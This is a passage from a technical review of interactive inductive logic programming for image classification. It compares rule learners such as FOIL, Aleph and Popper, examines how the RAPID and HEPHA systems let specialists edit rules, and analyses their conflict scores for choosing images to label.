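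RAPID keeps a predicate only if its significance exceeds a set threshold. For the ten rooms, treating "no cabinet" as a predicate in its own right, the scores are:

| Predicate | Calculation | Significance |
|---|---|---|
| microphone | 0.4 × ln(10/2) | 0.64 |
| table | 0.8 × ln(10/5) | 0.55 |
| no cabinet | 1.0 × ln(10/8) | 0.22 |
| person | 1.0 × ln(10/9) | 0.11 |

A threshold of 0.2 would sensibly remove "person", which is true of nearly every image. A threshold of 0.3 would also remove "no cabinet", which the first clause needs. The filter scores each predicate by itself, so it can't detect that two of them work well together.

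The filter also does little to remove objects that match a label by coincidence. A potted plant that appeared in one conference room and nowhere else would score 0.2 × ln 10 = 0.46, four times as much as "person". With so few labels, such coincidences are probably a greater danger than objects that appear everywhere.

RAPID's other shortcut is to try object types first. Wang and colleagues noticed that their rules contained far more predicates about object types than about anything else, so the learner considers other predicates, such as colours and overlaps, only after a clause contains more than a set number of object types. This makes object types even more dominant in the rules, because if a few objects are enough to exclude the negative examples, the clause is finished before the learner has tried any relations.

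RAPID's published algorithm also leaves out two of FOIL's safeguards. Quinlan limits the complexity of a clause: it may not take more bits to write down than a list of the positive examples it covers, which also helps when some labels are wrong. And when FOIL has finished a clause, it deletes any literal that the clause doesn't need. RAPID's final rule for highways shows why such a clean-up would be useful:

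```
highway(X) ← fence(X, F)
    ∨ (¬mountain(X, B) ∧ grass(X, A))
    ∨ ¬mountain(X, B)
    ∨ truck(X, G)
```

The second clause is redundant because the third covers every image without a mountain, with or without grass. The redundancy may come from the learner or from the simulated edits, but either way a specialist has to read a clause that doesn't change how any image is classified.

### Starting from one example

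FOIL's clean-up doesn't guarantee the shortest rule. Mooney notes that finding the fewest clauses that cover the examples is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly, and that the greedy approach only approximates the answer.

Progol, which Stephen Muggleton introduced in 1995, and its successor Aleph search differently. As Cropper and Dumančić explain, Aleph picks a positive example that the rule doesn't cover yet and builds the *bottom clause*, the most specific clause that covers it. This clause contains everything that the facts and the background knowledge imply about the example, within limits that the user sets. Aleph then looks for a more general version of the clause with a better score. By default, the score is the number of positive examples covered minus the number of negative examples covered. Aleph adds the best version to the rule, sets aside the positive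 examples that this version covers and picks another example.

Suppose Aleph starts from c2 and the user allows negated conditions. The bottom clause is:

```
table ∧ person ∧ ¬microphone ∧ ¬cabinet
```

Any clause that covers c2 can contain only these four literals, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible clauses, including the empty clause. "Table and no cabinet" scores 4 − 0 = 4, and none of the others scores higher.

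The bottom clause narrows the search more when the vocabulary is larger. If a detector can recognise 500 kinds of object and finds ten of them in the chosen photograph, Aleph considers only those ten, unless the user also allows negations. The bottom clause also supplies constants. If the photograph shows a bird with gray wings, the clause contains `gray`, and Aleph doesn't have to try every other colour. RAPID gets part of this benefit by taking its candidate predicates only from the positive examples. The drawback of Aleph's approach is its heavy reliance on the chosen image, which may be badly labelled or unusual.

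### Exact learners

Some newer systems consider whole rules instead of settling on one clause at a time. Several use *answer set programming*, a form of logic programming in which the user describes what a solution must satisfy and a general-purpose solver finds one. ILASP lists every clause that the user's settings allow, and the solver then chooses among them. FastLAS lets the user write the scoring function, so a hospital could, for example, penalise clauses that depend on an unreliable measurement.

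Popper, which Cropper helped to develop, proposes a hypothesis, tests it on the examples and uses each failure to rule out others. In the ten rooms, the rule "microphone" fails to cover c2, which it should cover. Adding a condition can't make a rule cover more images, so Popper can skip "microphone and person" as a complete rule. "Table" wrongly covers k1, and "table or microphone" would cover it too, so Popper can also skip that. Another group of learners trains a neural network instead of searching in this way.

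The guarantees differ, and all of them hold only within the limits that the user sets on the hypotheses:

| Learner | What it guarantees |
|---|---|
| FOIL | nothing about the length of the rule; the search can fail even if a correct rule exists |
| Progol | the clause that compresses the examples most, for each starting example, but not the best set of clauses |
| Aleph | nothing about the length or coverage of the whole rule |
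| ILASP | the shortest hypothesis that fits the examples; a version for noisy labels finds the best coverage |
| FastLAS | the best hypothesis according to the user's scoring function |
| Popper | the hypothesis with the fewest literals that fits the examples |

For the ten rooms, Popper and ILASP would find the same rule as FOIL, because it is the only rule with at most three literals that fits all ten labels. Unlike FOIL, they would also establish that no shorter rule fits.

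This certainty takes a lot of computation. A clause may require or forbid each of RAPID's 112 bird attributes, which gives about 1.85 million possible clauses of up to three literals, and a rule can combine many of them. FOIL would score at most 224 literals at each step. Cropper and Dumančić report that systems that list every clause in advance handle long clauses poorly, and that those using answer set programming have particular trouble with real numbers, which rules about areas and ratios need. Popper handles large or infinite sets of values better.

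More importantly, the guarantees cover only the labelled images, not new ones. Many learners prefer short rules on the assumption that these make fewer mistakes on unseen examples, but Cropper and Dumančić cite work by Pedro Domingos showing that this assumption, taken literally, is false. An exact learner would also choose "microphone" over "a person who overlaps a microphone", as FOIL did. For a specialist with a dozen labelled photographs, a near miss is probably more useful than a proof that the rule is as short as possible.

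### Lists of objects and relations between them

A *propositional* rule uses only tests that apply to the image as a whole, such as whether its cup-to-disc ratio is above 0.31. Such tests fit into the columns of a table, so a decision tree can express the rule too. The tree may be clumsier, however. Take HEPHA's example rule for a bird called the prothonotary warbler:

```
prothonotary_warbler(X) ←
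    (has_breast_color(X, yellow) ∧ has_crown_color(X, yellow))
    ∨ (has_wing_color(X, gray) ∧ ¬has_breast_pattern(X, striped))
```

A tree that starts with the breast colour has to test the wings and the breast pattern in two places, once for birds without a yellow breast and once for birds with a yellow breast but a different crown. Mooney notes that for some sets of rules this repetition makes the tree exponentially larger.

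A relational rule goes further because the same variable can appear in several literals. Quinlan tested FOIL on drawings of ten trains, five heading east and five heading west, with different numbers of cars. It found this rule in 0.2 seconds:

```
eastbound(T) ← has_car(T, C) ∧ ¬long(C) ∧ ¬open_top(C)
```

A train is eastbound if it has a car that is both short and closed. The repeated C in the rule makes both conditions apply to the same car. If one train has a short closed car and a long open one, and another has a short open car and a long closed one, a table with the columns "has a short car", "has a long car", "has an open car" and "has a closed car" would contain "yes" in every column for both trains, so no decision tree using that table could separate them. Someone could add a column for "has a short closed car", but they would have to think of it beforehand, and the number of such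 combinations grows quickly. Some tree learners avoid this limit by using variables too. TILDE, which Cropper and Dumančić describe, builds decision trees whose tests are logical conditions of the kind FOIL uses.

RAPID's learner can find relational rules, but almost all the published ones are propositional, including those for birds and glaucoma. For occupations and traffic scenes, the learner could use overlaps between objects, but none of the final rules for cooks, teachers, farmers, downtown streets and highways includes one. The rules define a cook as someone pictured with a bowl, a cabinet or food, and a downtown street as any road scene with a building. The closest to a relational rule is a clause for teachers that requires a woman and something brown, but no relation between them.

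HEPHA's conference-room rule contains a relation, `Overlap(person, microphone)`, but its arguments are object types rather than variables, so it amounts to one more yes-or-no column. With a detector that recognises 80 object types, covering every pair of different types would take 3,160 such columns, which a decision tree could still handle.

The learned rules probably lack relations for several reasons. In RAPID's notation, an overlap between two named objects takes three literals, one for each object and one for the overlap, whereas the clauses for traffic scenes average 1.1 literals and those for occupations 1.5. The preference for object types also favours clauses without relations. The tasks may not need relations either, since a bowl is good evidence of a cook wherever it stands. RAPID's results are therefore weak evidence about tasks that do need relations, such as deciding whether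 a tumour touches fat.

Such tasks are also harder to search. When FOIL adds a literal with a new variable, it splits each image into one row for every part the variable could stand for. A scan with 30 regions becomes 30 rows after `contains(X, A)` and 900 after `contains(X, B)`, including those in which A and B are the same region. FOIL uses these rows to calculate the shares of positives in its gain formula, but it multiplies by the number of earlier positive rows that still have at least one match, so an image doesn't gain weight merely because a literal matches it in many ways. The number of possible literals also grows, because a relation such as `touches` can take any pair of the variables introduced so far, or one of them and a new one.

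## Correcting labels, clauses and explanations

FOIL's rule for the ten rooms has a faulty clause, which classifies any picture with a microphone as a conference room. A specialist who notices this can label a picture that the clause gets wrong, rewrite the clause, tell the learner to keep or avoid certain clauses, or reject part of an explanation. HEPHA supports all of these except the rejection of explanations, which Schmid and Finzel added to Aleph. The corrections differ in how much freedom they leave the learner:

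| Correction | What the learner receives | What the learner can still do |
|---|---|---|
| label or relabel an image | a new or changed example | choose any rule that fits the labels |
| edit a clause | nothing, unless the specialist also locks the clause | bring back the old clause in the next round |
| require a clause | a fixed part of the rule | add other clauses, including broader ones |
| forbid a clause | one clause that it may not use | use a slightly different clause |
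| reject part of an explanation | a condition that later clauses must meet | use any clause that meets the condition |

### Labelling another picture

Suppose the specialist finds a photograph of an empty recording studio, with a microphone but no table, cabinet or person, and labels it "other". When FOIL runs again with this sixth negative example, it still begins with "a table and no cabinet", which leaves only c5 to cover. "Microphone" is again the best literal, with a gain of 1.81, but it now covers the studio as well, so FOIL has to add another literal. Only "person" excludes the studio, and the clause becomes:

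`has_object(X, microphone) ∧ has_object(X, person)`

The specialist has improved the clause without reading it, but only because the studio was empty. If someone had been singing into the microphone, the studio would have had the same facts as c5, and no rule could have separated the two.

In HEPHA, the specialist mostly corrects labels that the system has assigned. The gallery shows whether a person or the system labelled each image, and a corrected image becomes an example for the next round. One correction can affect several rules, because a positive example for one class is a negative example for the others.

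Relabelling an image can't correct a classifier that gives the right label for the wrong reason. In *Learning Expressive First Order Rules*, a set of slides on correcting ILP classifiers for colon cancer, Finzel (2019) gives two explanations for calling a tissue sample cancerous. One is that it contains a tumour, and the other is that it contains fascia, a sheet of connective tissue. Both lead to the same label, so a pathologist who could only relabel images couldn't correct the fascia rule, which would misclassify healthy samples that contain fascia.

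### HEPHA's editor

HEPHA displays each rule as a set of coloured blocks, with "or" blocks between the clauses. The specialist can:

- drag a literal or a clause to another place;
- add a literal, a negation or a new clause;
- edit a value, for instance by replacing "cabinet" with "bed";
- remove a literal or a clause;
- lock a clause, so that later rounds keep it;
- ban a clause, so that later rounds leave it out.

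A "Preview" button applies the edited rules to all the images and recalculates the accuracy, so the specialist can try an edit before the learner runs again. This saves time, because generating new rules took about 45 seconds per round in HEPHA's user study.

Zhou and colleagues state that the learner may reintroduce a removed literal in the next round. Locks and bans are meant to last, but they apply to whole clauses. Zhou and colleagues describe no way to ban a literal from every clause, so a specialist who wanted HEPHA to ignore whiteboards would have to ban each whiteboard clause as it appeared.

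The position of a block matters as much as its content. Zhou and colleagues illustrate the editor with an invented ecologist, Dr. Franklin, who labels photographs of four types of forest. HEPHA's first rule identifies mangrove forests by their tree roots, and Franklin "strengthens" it by adding "has water pool" and "has crabs". If he adds these blocks to the clause about roots, the rule will miss every mangrove photograph without a visible crab. If he makes them separate clauses, any picture with a pool will count as a mangrove forest. Zhou and colleagues don't specify which he does, and a user without a background in logic could easily choose the wrong one.

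The editor accepts only rules made of clauses joined by "or", with no "or" inside a clause. One participant in the user study wanted more complex rules, for example that a picture must contain A together with either B or C, but not both. HEPHA can already express this with two clauses:

`(A ∧ B ∧ ¬C) ∨ (A ∧ ¬B ∧ C)`

The restriction therefore does not limit what the rules can express, but it is inconvenient. Long conditions need many clauses, and a specialist who later changes A has to change it in each of them.

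### Required and forbidden clauses

HEPHA uses RAPID's learning algorithm, which takes two sets of clauses in addition to the labelled images. The final rule must include every clause in the *must-include set* and none in the *must-exclude set*. HEPHA's locks correspond to the first set and its bans to the second. Both sets cause problems in the algorithm as published.

Suppose the specialist edits the microphone clause to read "a microphone and a person", and locks it. The new clause covers c1 and c5. The published algorithm puts it into the rule but doesn't set aside the positive examples that it covers, so FOIL starts with all five conference rooms and finds the same two clauses as before. The rule becomes:

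```
conference_room(X) ←
    (has_object(X, microphone) ∧ has_object(X, person))
    ∨ (has_object(X, table) ∧ ¬has_object(X, cabinet))
    ∨ has_object(X, microphone)
```

The locked clause remains but no longer has any effect, because the last clause covers every picture with a microphone, with or without a person. The rules therefore classify the empty recording studio as a conference room again. Setting aside c1 and c5 at the start would prevent this. FOIL would then need to cover only c2, c3 and c4, and it would stop after learning "a table and no cabinet", which covers all three.

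A different problem arises if the specialist bans the clause "microphone" instead of editing it. FOIL finds "a table and no cabinet", then searches for a clause that covers c5 and again finds "microphone". The algorithm rejects this clause because it is in the must-exclude set, so c5 remains uncovered. The next search has the same examples and gains, so it can return the same clause again.

The learner could escape this loop by starting from the second-best literal. For c5 that is "no cabinet", with a gain of 0.58, and the best addition to it is "microphone". The learner may use the resulting clause, "no cabinet and a microphone", because it is not the banned one, but it also covers the empty studio. Banning every clause that contains a microphone would be too strict. Only the microphone distinguishes c5 from b1 and b2, so no permitted clause could cover c5 without covering them too. In that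 case the system should report that it cannot explain c5, so that the specialist can check the label or add a predicate.

Published algorithms often omit details, so the actual programs may handle these cases correctly. Some participants in HEPHA's user study locked good clauses and then labelled more images to get additional clauses, and seemed satisfied with the results. A simple test would be to ban a clause, rerun the learner on the same labels and see whether the clause or a close variant comes back.

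### Rejecting part of an explanation

Bruckert and colleagues describe *mutual explanation* as a step-by-step dialogue in which the system explains its decisions and the specialist can respond with corrections. They argue that physicians can't correct a black-box system's errors this way because they can't see which rules it has learned. Schmid and Finzel implement the idea in Aleph, where a medical expert can ask for an explanation in words and any corrections constrain the next search.

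Finzel distinguishes explanations at three levels. The broadest is the whole rule for a class. A single clause explains one subgroup within the class, and a *proof* explains one image by showing how its facts satisfy a clause. For the invented scan from the section on extracting facts, the proof replaces the variables with the scan's own regions:

```
contains(scan1, r1)    tumour(r1)
contains(scan1, r2)    fat(r2)
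touches(r1, r2)
```

In words, scan1 belongs to the class because it contains a tumour that touches fat. A program can produce such a sentence from a template for each predicate, recording which literal each phrase came from. When the pathologist marks a phrase, the program can then look up the literal they object to.

Schmid and Finzel use colon tumours of stage pT3 as an example. These tumours have grown past the muscle and into tissue such as fat. Suppose Aleph has learned this clause:

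`contains(X, A) ∧ tumour(A) ∧ contains(X, B) ∧ touches(A, B)`

It covers any scan in which a tumour touches another region, including scans of earlier tumours that have reached only the muscle. The clause is too general, so it has to gain a literal. The pathologist looks at the explanation for a wrongly classified scan, marks the phrase "the tumour touches region r2", and specifies that r2 would have to be fat. The resulting constraint might be:

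*Reject any clause for pT3 that contains* `touches(A, B)` *with a tumour A, unless it also contains* `fat(B)`.

Aleph then has to add `fat(B)` to the clause, which no longer covers tumours that touch only muscle.

Now suppose that the clause has become too specific, because the few labelled pT3 scans happened to have something else in common:

```
contains(X, A) ∧ tumour(A) ∧ contains(X, B) ∧ fat(B) ∧ touches(A, B)
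    ∧ contains(X, C) ∧ muscle(C) ∧ touches(B, C)
```

This clause also requires the fat to touch the muscle, so it misses scans in which the tumour has grown between the two and separated them, although these are plainly pT3. The pathologist marks "the fat touches the muscle" as irrelevant, and the program excludes that literal from clauses for pT3. Without it, the clause covers those scans as long as they show some muscle. If the pathologist also marks the mention of muscle as irrelevant, the clause loses that condition too.

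Omissions are harder to correct than false alarms, because an image that no clause covers has no proof to mark. The pathologist has to read the clauses and work out which literal failed. One of HEPHA's users asked for help finding which predicates were missing when a rule didn't apply to an image. A program could list the literals in each clause that the image fails to satisfy, showing the clause with the fewest failures first.

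#### From one scan to a general constraint

The pathologist is looking at one scan, but the constraint applies to all of them. A contact between fat and muscle may be irrelevant in this scan but informative in another. A more cautious program would let the pathologist specify whether the objection applies only to this image, to this clause or to the whole class. Finzel leaves how to derive global constraints from a user's feedback to future work. CoReX, a later system, uses similar constraints on rules about a neural network's internal features.

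Constraints can also reveal wrong labels. Aleph builds each clause from the facts of one positive example, so if the pathologist requires every clause to include a tumour that touches fat, Aleph can't build an acceptable clause from a scan that doesn't show such a tumour. If somebody labelled that scan pT3 by mistake, it remains an exception outside the general clauses, and the pathologist can look at it again. Without the constraint, Aleph might have added a misleading clause to the rule, based on an accidental feature of the scan such as fascia.

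Finzel concludes that the approach helps to identify such errors in medical data. However, the proof of concept used only corrections that make a clause more specific, by restricting its literals or the values a variable can take, so it provides evidence about removing false alarms but not about recovering missed cases.

Finzel also lists computing time as an open problem, and a constraint can lengthen the search. If the bottom clause has 30 literals, there are 435 possible clauses with two literals, 4,060 with three and 27,405 with four, ignoring the restrictions on how variables can be linked. If a constraint rejects a satisfactory clause with two literals, Aleph may have to search the longer ones for a replacement.

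Other constraints speed up the search. If the pathologist forbids a literal, Aleph can delete it from the bottom clause before the search begins, which halves the number of possible clauses. If a rejected clause has no acceptable extensions, the program can skip them all. It should not skip the extensions of the overly general pT3 clause, because the correct clause is one of them. In *The Aleph Manual*, Srinivasan lists user-defined constraints and user-defined pruning as separate features, so Aleph already had much of what an interactive version needs.

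### Learners that ask questions

Interactive ILP is much older than RAPID. Around 1990, Luc De Raedt developed CLINT, which asks the user yes-or-no questions about examples it constructs. The answers help determine how far it generalises a clause.

A learner of this kind could start from c5 and the most specific clause that covers it: a person and a microphone, but no table and no cabinet. To see if it can drop "person", it might ask whether a room with a microphone but no person, table or cabinet is a conference room. The specialist would say no, so the learner would keep "person". It might then ask about a room with a person, a microphone and a cabinet, but no table. If the specialist said yes, it could drop "no cabinet". Dropping "no table" may not need a question, because c1 is an example of a conference room with a person, a microphone and a table. Dropping "microphone" would make the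 clause cover b1 and b2, which the specialist has labelled "other". The learner would end up with "a person and a microphone" after two questions.

This is an efficient way to get near misses, but it suits images less well than symbolic examples. Specialists are good at judging pictures, but "a microphone but no person, table or cabinet" is only a description that could fit a recording studio, a stage or a conference room before anyone arrives. The system could look for a matching photograph, but the collection may not contain one.

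Other learners rely on the person to find the mistake by prompting for a counterexample to the current hypothesis, an approach Francesco Bergadano used. Aleph has a similar mode. SWI-Prolog's *Simple illustration of using Aleph to do incremental learning* shows a user teaching Aleph list membership. The user enters an example, can answer Aleph's proposals with "ok" or "overgeneral", and can also give a reason. In one reply, the user rejects a clause as overgeneral because 1 is not a member of the list [2, 3]. This would refute, for instance, a clause stating that everything is a member of every non-empty list.

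A counterexample of this kind corrects the clause and gives the learner a new negative example. For images, it also avoids questions about rooms that don't exist. But the specialist has to find the counterexample, which takes little effort for lists and a lot for a collection of ten thousand photographs. HEPHA's gallery makes the search easier, since users can filter the images by label and look for ones that don't belong.

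Most of these programs required the user to understand logic notation. Deane and Ray address this problem in *Interactive Model Refinement in Relational Domains with Inductive Logic Programming* (2023), a conference poster about a visual interface for exploring and editing relational rules. They note that earlier visual interfaces for editing models needed tabular data, while ILP systems that could handle relations required expertise in logic. Ray also worked with Steve Moyle in 2021 on interactive ILP for analysing cyber attacks.

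Relational clauses are harder to edit with blocks than HEPHA's rules. A block for "has a cabinet" means the same thing wherever the user puts it, but the meaning of `touches(A, B)` depends on what the rest of the clause says about A and B. If a pathologist dragged it from a clause in which B is fat into one in which B is muscle, the block would look the same but would now mean that the tumour touches muscle. An interface for these clauses therefore has to show which parts of the image each variable refers to, perhaps by highlighting them in an example scan.

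### How far an edit reaches

Rules are attractive partly because a specialist can edit one clause and leave the others unchanged, whereas retraining a neural network can change its output for any image. The specialist usually edits a clause because of one image, but the edit applies to every image the clause covers, so it can also change the labels the rules assign to other images.

For the rule of a single class, the affected images are easy to define:

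| Edit | Images whose classification can change |
|---|---|
| delete a clause | those that only this clause covered |
| add a literal to a clause | those that only this clause covered and that the longer clause no longer covers |
| remove a literal from a clause | those that the shorter clause covers and the old rule did not |
| add a clause | those that the new clause covers and the old rule did not |

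Suppose the system applies the conference-room rule to 1,000 photographs, of which 40 contain a microphone. The clause "a table and no cabinet" also covers 25 of the 40, so the other 15 depend on the microphone clause. Of those 15, 12 are conference rooms and 3 are empty recording studios. A specialist who sees one of the studios and deletes the microphone clause corrects 3 labels but makes 12 others wrong. Adding "person" to the clause corrects the same 3 labels without making any others wrong, if people are visible in all 12 conference rooms. Both edits would seem to work to a specialist who checked only the photograph that prompted them.

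Changing a numeric threshold has the same effect. If an eye specialist raised the cup-to-disc threshold from 0.31 to 0.35, every eye with a ratio between the two values would change from glaucoma to normal. One of the six eyes in the earlier example has a ratio of 0.33, and the specialist had labelled it "glaucoma". A program could easily detect this contradiction and prompt the specialist to say whether the label or the threshold is wrong.

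When there are several classes, each has its own rule, so an edit to one rule can also leave an image satisfying several rules or none. Narrowing the rule for conference rooms may leave some of the excluded pictures without a label, while broadening it may add pictures that already satisfy the rule for kitchens.

In the next round of learning, the change can also affect clauses that the specialist didn't edit. If the learner sets aside the positive examples that a locked clause covers, as it should, it calculates the gains for the other clauses from fewer images and may choose different literals or thresholds for them.

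#### Checking an edit

HEPHA's main check is the accuracy on a separate set of labelled images, the *holdout set*. It shows the accuracy overall and for each class, and the preview updates these figures after an edit. However, with ten images per class, a single image changes the accuracy for its class by ten percentage points, so smaller effects are likely to go unnoticed. If an edit changes 15 labels out of 1,000, there is a 74% chance that a random holdout set of 20 images contains none of the 15, in which case the displayed accuracy would stay the same whether the edit was good or bad.

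The accuracy figures for each class can also be misleading. One of HEPHA's users said that a rule with high accuracy might be too general. This makes sense if the figure for conference rooms is the share of real conference rooms that the rule recognises. In the ten rooms, the clause "has a person" would score 100% because all five conference rooms contain a person, but it also covers four of the five other rooms. The user dealt with this by looking through the images the system had assigned to the class, correcting the wrong ones and generating the rules again.

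If the specialist keeps editing until the holdout accuracy looks good, that figure will tend to overestimate accuracy on new images. The learner never sees the holdout images, but the specialist's choices now depend on them. A second set of labelled images, used only once at the end, would give a fairer estimate but require more labels.

The most direct check would be to compare the labels before and after an edit and show the specialist only the images whose labels changed. In the example with 1,000 photographs, deleting the microphone clause would bring up 15 pictures, and the specialist would see in less than a minute that most of them really are conference rooms. If an edit changed several hundred labels, the specialist could look at a random sample. The comparison needs no additional labels and works for edited clauses, new constraints and corrected images. It also works for a retrained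 neural network, but with rules the system can identify the clause responsible for each change, so the specialist knows what to edit next.

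## Choosing what the specialist should look at next

After each round of learning, the specialist has time to check only a few of the hundreds of images that the rules have labelled. In *active learning*, a program chooses those few. The usual method is *uncertainty sampling*, which picks the images that the current model classifies with the least confidence, on the assumption that their labels will improve it the most. RAPID and HEPHA can't use this method directly, because a logical rule either covers an image or doesn't, so it gives no confidence score.

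### Uncertainty needs probabilities

Suppose a neural network gives these probabilities to two photographs:

| Photograph | Conference room | Kitchen | Bedroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

*Least-confidence* sampling picks the photograph with the lowest top probability, which is B. *Margin* sampling picks the one with the smallest gap between the two highest probabilities, which is A. *Entropy* sampling picks the one with the most evenly spread probabilities, which is B, with 1.57 bits against 1.23. Zhdanov (2019), in *Diverse mini-batch Active Learning*, found that margin sampling beat random choice in every experiment, while the other two often did worse than random choice.

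All three measures also need calibrated probabilities. In *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning*, Bui, Maifeld-Carucci and Liu (2025) randomly distorted a digit-recognising network's confidence from one image to the next. Least-confidence sampling then selected less useful images to label, and the network was less accurate than with their own method, which first selects the images whose probabilities seem least trustworthy.

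A rule gives no probabilities, so every picture that "a table and no cabinet" covers looks equally certain. A system could calculate a probability from the detector's scores, but this would reflect uncertainty about whether the picture contains a cabinet, not about whether the clause describes conference rooms well.

RAPID looks for disagreement instead. *Committee-Based Sample Selection for Probabilistic Classifiers* (2011) describes an older, related method. Several versions of a classifier, the "committee", each label an example, and the learner asks a person about the examples on which they disagree. RAPID has only one rule per class, but each image should belong to exactly one class. If two rules cover the same image, at least one is wrong, and if no rule covers it, the rules are incomplete.

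### RAPID's conflict score

RAPID first measures how close an image comes to satisfying each rule. The *clause satisfaction ratio* is the share of a clause's literals that are true of the image, taken for whichever of the rule's clauses has the highest share:

ratio(image, rule) = max over the rule's clauses of (satisfied literals / all literals in the clause)

The score of an image is then:

- 0, if exactly one rule covers the image;
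- 0.6 × L + U otherwise.

L is the number of labels, meaning the number of rules that cover the image, and U is 1 minus the mean ratio over the rules that don't cover it.

Take an invented photograph of someone's set for filming cooking videos. It shows a cabinet, a microphone and a lamp, but no table, bed, pillow or curtain. The current rules are:

```
conference_room(X) ← (table ∧ ¬cabinet) ∨ microphone
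kitchen(X)         ← cabinet
bedroom(X)         ← (bed ∧ lamp ∧ ¬table) ∨ (pillow ∧ curtain)
```

The first two rules cover the photograph, so L is 2. The bedroom rule doesn't cover it. The photograph satisfies two of the three literals in that rule's first clause and none in its second, so the ratio is 2/3 and U is 1/3. The score is 0.6 × 2 + 0.33 = 1.53.

An image with two labels scores at least 1.2 and an image with none scores at most 1, so RAPID always ranks unresolved conflicts above gaps in the rules. That order seems sensible when the classes are easily confused, but it could delay finding a subgroup that no clause describes.

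The larger weakness is that RAPID gives an image a score of 0, and so treats it as settled, when a single rule covers it, even if that rule is wrong. For example, the microphone clause labels the empty recording studio from the previous section a conference room, and no other rule gives it a different label. A committee could catch this mistake. The rules "a microphone" and "a microphone and a person" both fit the labels of the original ten rooms, but only the first covers the empty studio. A learner that kept several such rules for each class could therefore ask the specialist about the studio, though it would have to search more in each round.

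### Should near misses come first or last?

HEPHA takes its method of suggesting images from RAPID, but Zhou and colleagues describe the score differently. In their account, a high score means that several rules cover the image or come close to covering it. An image that almost satisfies another rule should therefore move up the list, whereas RAPID's formula moves it down. They give no formula of their own, but replacing U with the mean ratio itself would match their description. The order of the images can then change completely:

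| Rules that cover the image | Ratio for each other rule | RAPID's formula | HEPHA's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| two | 2/3 | 1.53 | 1.87 |
| two | 0 | 2.20 | 1.20 |
| none | 2/3 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| none | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The difference matters most for images without a label. RAPID's formula favours images that have nothing in common with any rule. Some will belong to a subgroup that the rules have missed, such as conference rooms that contain only a screen and a row of chairs. Others will be blurred images in which the detector found nothing, and labelling those wastes the specialist's time. Even an image from a missed subgroup gives the learner little information, because the learner can base the new clause on any object that appears only in that image.

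HEPHA's description favours pictures that a clause only just fails to cover. A label for such a picture usually tests one literal. If the picture shows a conference room, the literal that excluded it is probably too strict, and if it doesn't, the label supports keeping the literal. A specialist who reads the rule can see which literal the label tests.

Research on teaching with examples also supports this. In 1970, Patrick Winston sped up a program's learning of concepts such as "arch" by showing it near misses. Rabold, Siebers and Schmid (2021) build on that work in *Generating Contrastive Explanations for Inductive Logic Programming*. They asked 73 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how well explanations show what a concept excludes. For "grandfather", a near miss (the grandmother) averaged 4.30, a more distant counterexample 3.67 and the rule itself 2.95. For arches made of blocks, the near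 miss had a much smaller lead, 3.95 to 3.82. The study collected opinions about explanations and didn't test whether seeing near misses helped people classify better.

HEPHA's version is probably better for a specialist once every class has a reasonable rule, while RAPID's is more useful for finding subgroups that the rules have missed. But the ratio is a rough measure of closeness in either version. Negated literals are true of most pictures, so a photograph in which the detector found nothing satisfies half of "a table and no cabinet". Counting only the literals that aren't negated would avoid this.

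### Keeping the chosen images varied

Taking the highest-scoring images has another drawback. Images with the same facts always have the same score, so the top of the list can fill up with images that the rules must classify the same way. Once the specialist has labelled one of them, labelling another usually adds almost no information.

Both systems therefore choose in two steps. First, they keep the *n* images with the highest scores. Then they group these with *k-means clustering* and suggest the image nearest the centre of each group. The clustering program represents each image as a list of numbers, one per predicate, such as 1 for a cabinet and 0 for no cabinet. It places *k* centres among the images, assigns each image to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its images, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

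Suppose the six highest-scoring pictures are four kitchens with a microphone and two bedrooms with a cabinet. Grouping them with *k* = 2 would probably give the specialist one kitchen and one bedroom, whereas taking the two highest scores could give two kitchens. The numbers describing each picture need similar scales. If one were an area of 20,000 pixels, it would outweigh all the zeros and ones, and the groups would mostly reflect size.

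Zhdanov had used the same two steps with ordinary probabilistic classifiers and found that the best *n* depends on the collection. In most experiments, the program kept the 1,000 most uncertain examples and chose 100 of them. Keeping 5,000 worked better for handwritten digits, but for a smaller set of product descriptions, it did worse than plain uncertainty sampling after about 300 labels. A specialist's collection may hold only a few hundred images, so a large *n* would soon include images on which the rules don't conflict.

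Clustering is necessary only because the specialist labels several images per round. If the learner ran again after each labeled image, the new rules would usually determine how to classify its duplicates, but HEPHA takes 45 seconds per round, so the specialist would spend most of the session waiting.

### The traffic-scene test

Wang and colleagues compared four ways of choosing images on RAPID's traffic scenes. They measured the *hit rate*, the share of chosen images that the current rules had in fact labelled wrongly:

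| How RAPID chose the images | Average hit rate |
|---|---|
| at random | 42.2% |
| for diversity only | 40.0% |
| by conflict score only | 71.1% |
| by conflict score, then diversity | 76.7% |

Roughly four in ten randomly chosen images need correcting, which shows how common errors were. Choosing for diversity alone does no better, which makes sense because it ignores the rules. Choosing by conflict score raises the share to about seven in ten. This is a large improvement, but part of it is built in, because an image with two labels or none always needs correcting.

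The gain from adding diversity is less certain. If the four figures are simple proportions, they could come from as few as 90 images per method, in which case the difference between 71.1% and 76.7% would be five images. A hit rate also understates the benefit of clustering, because five errors of the same kind count as much as five different ones.

The test doesn't help choose between RAPID's formula and HEPHA's description, because most clauses in RAPID's final rules for traffic scenes have a single literal. An unsatisfied rule made of such clauses has a ratio of 0, so both versions would mostly rank the images by their number of labels.

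### Few labels favour typical images

Finding the most instructive images differs somewhat from finding errors, especially early on. Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022), in *Active Learning on a Budget*, argue that typical examples should be labelled when there are few labels, and that uncertain ones become useful only when there are many. Their program groups the images and picks one from the densest part of each group. With ten labels chosen this way, a network that also learned from unlabelled images recognised ten kinds of object with 93.2% accuracy, an improvement of 39.4% over random choice.

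Machnio, Nielsen and Mehdipour Ghazi (2026), in *A Mechanism-Driven Theory of Phase Transitions in Active Learning*, divide active learning into three phases. Typical images help most at first, then images that cover the whole range, and finally images the model is uncertain about. On a collection with 100 kinds of object, the first phase lasted about 5,000 labels. *MedCAL-Bench* (2025) also notes that, for medical images, methods based on uncertainty do worse than those based on diversity when there are no labels to start from.

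These findings may not count against RAPID's conflict score, even though RAPID works with a few dozen labels, because they concern neural networks, whose estimates of their own uncertainty are poor when labels are scarce. Good pretrained features also shortened the first phase in Machnio and colleagues' experiments, and a rule learner starts from named features. The findings still apply to the first few labels, when there are no rules that could conflict. Clustering the whole collection would be a sensible way to choose those. Zhdanov found that it beat a random start for the first few batches on all but one of the datasets.

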